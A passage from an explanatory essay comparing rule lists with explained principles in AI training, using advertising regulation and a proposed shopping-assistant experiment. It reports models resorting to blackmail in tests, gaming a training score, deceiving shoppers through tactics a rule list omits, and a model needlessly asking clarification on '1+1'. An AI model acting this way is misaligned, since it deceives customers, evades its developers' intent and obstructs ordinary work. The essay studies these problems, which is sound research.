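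The researchers also compared two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. One would expect this from a model that had learned the listed cases better than their purpose, although the two models also differed in other ways.

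These experiments didn't compare a list of rules with the same list plus reasons, and the temptations didn't include misleading customers. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to game its score when training rewards doing so. An assistant rewarded for sales is in that position, so giving it reasons for its rules might have less effect.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted these methods to teach Gemini 3 Flash several good traits, and its behavior improved on four kinds of tests that differed from the training examples. But the model also learned unintended patterns. In an early attempt, the team trained it on examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague, and it began asking what users meant by "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask every time. A shopping assistant trained to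 mention drawbacks might similarly list so many trivial ones that buyers overlook the smog.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that choose well and why they avoid the alternative. The model did better on multiple-choice questions resembling those documents. On realistic chat and agent tests, it did about as well overall as a model trained on documents about AI systems that choose badly. So explaining the reasons isn't always enough. However, the experiment left out the usual safety training, and including it might have helped the lesson carry over.

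The effect may not last either. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the benefit of teaching a value through documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit in their study survived further training, but this further training included many exercises in avoiding harm.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

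Both companies now combine broad principles with firm rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains what Claude should weigh, so that it can act well in situations that rules might not anticipate. Anthropic compares this to trusting an experienced professional instead of requiring "rigid checklists." The document still has hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples, which makes it far more specific than a single instruction to do good.

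OpenAI's Model Spec has a small set of hard rules that users and the businesses building on its models can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can change. When instructions conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the one with more authority. The October revision reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removed most of its detailed style guidance. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, the revision also clarifies how the model should use judgment in unfamiliar situations.

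Both documents therefore resemble the Green Guides, which combine general principles with worked examples, more than a one-line ban on a phrase. The argument from firms is weaker for them than for a rubric that only lists forbidden words. But the documents describe what a developer wants, and the training score may measure only part of that. OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

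### The case for firm rules

OpenAI defends explicit rules partly on grounds of accountability. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe," the public couldn't debate where the limits should be, and users couldn't tell whether a strange answer was a mistake or the intended behavior. A more intelligent model wouldn't solve this, because people disagree about how to trade one value against another. A model also has access only to the current conversation, so a clear rule can be safer than its guess about the user's circumstances.

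A general principle also leaves interpretation to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on Kundu and colleagues, warns that a model will interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" according to its training data, and that the resulting bias may be hard to see before release. This is a particular concern for marketing, where a model trained on millions of advertisements might treat "as gentle as mountain air" as fair to customers.

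Some deception is easy to specify. A program can check whether an assistant claimed that a product had a feature not listed in the product database, without a grader judging the net impression. It would be a mistake to drop that check because it misses subtler tactics. The developer can keep the rule, explain its purpose in training, and test for the tactics it doesn't cover.

### An experiment that would test the comparison

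Researchers could extend the test with two shopping assistants by using a list that omits some deceptive tactics. They might start with ten tactics, including false claims about features, invented statistics, "up to" figures, vague praise, true but irrelevant claims like "No CFCs," and silence about a known drawback. They would randomly choose five to list and withhold the other five from training. Repeating this with different halves would show whether the results depend on which tactics were listed.

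All the assistants would start from the same model, preferably one without earlier training in honesty. They would differ in what the training rewards and what rules it includes:

| Sales reward | Rules in training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | The model's starting behavior |
| No | List of five tactics | Whether a list alone changes the use of unlisted tactics |
| Yes | None | How much deception the sales reward causes |
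| Yes | List of five tactics | Whether the list causes displacement |
| Yes | List with reasons | Whether reasons spread the lesson to unlisted tactics |
| Yes | List and a general ban on creating false beliefs | Whether a general clause reduces displacement |

Real shoppers would then each talk to one assistant. They would get a small budget to spend and could keep any money left over. Afterwards they would answer questions such as "Does this spray add to smog?" Another group would read a plain fact sheet for comparison. To test whether a particular tactic caused a false belief, the researchers could show other shoppers the same sales pitch with that tactic removed.

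Suppose the assistant with a sales reward and no rules misleads 20 of every 100 shoppers through the listed tactics and 10 through the withheld ones. With the list, those figures might become 2 and 19. The listed tactics would then mislead 18 fewer shoppers and the withheld ones 9 more, so the displacement rate would be 50%, although the total would still fall from 30 to 21. If the figures instead became 2 and 4, the model would have generalized from the listed tactics to the withheld ones. Deception through the withheld tactics would have fallen, whereas the argument from firms implies that it would rise.

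People should judge the final conversations, since the grader used in training may have blind spots that the assistants have learned to exploit. Each version would need several training runs, in models of different sizes, because the general principle in Kundu's experiment was effective against the listed traits only in the largest model. The researchers should also repeat the tests after a few thousand examples of unrelated training, in case the effect of the original training weakens.

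To compare models with firms directly, the researchers could hire human copywriters, pay them a commission, and give them the same products and lists. Copywriters don't have a large company's lawyers or years of sales data, so they would probably find fewer substitutes than a real firm. But if the copywriters replaced half of the banned deception and the models replaced almost none, the history of advertising rules would be a poor guide to training. If both groups used the same substitutes at similar rates, developers could use that history to decide which unlisted tactics to test for first.
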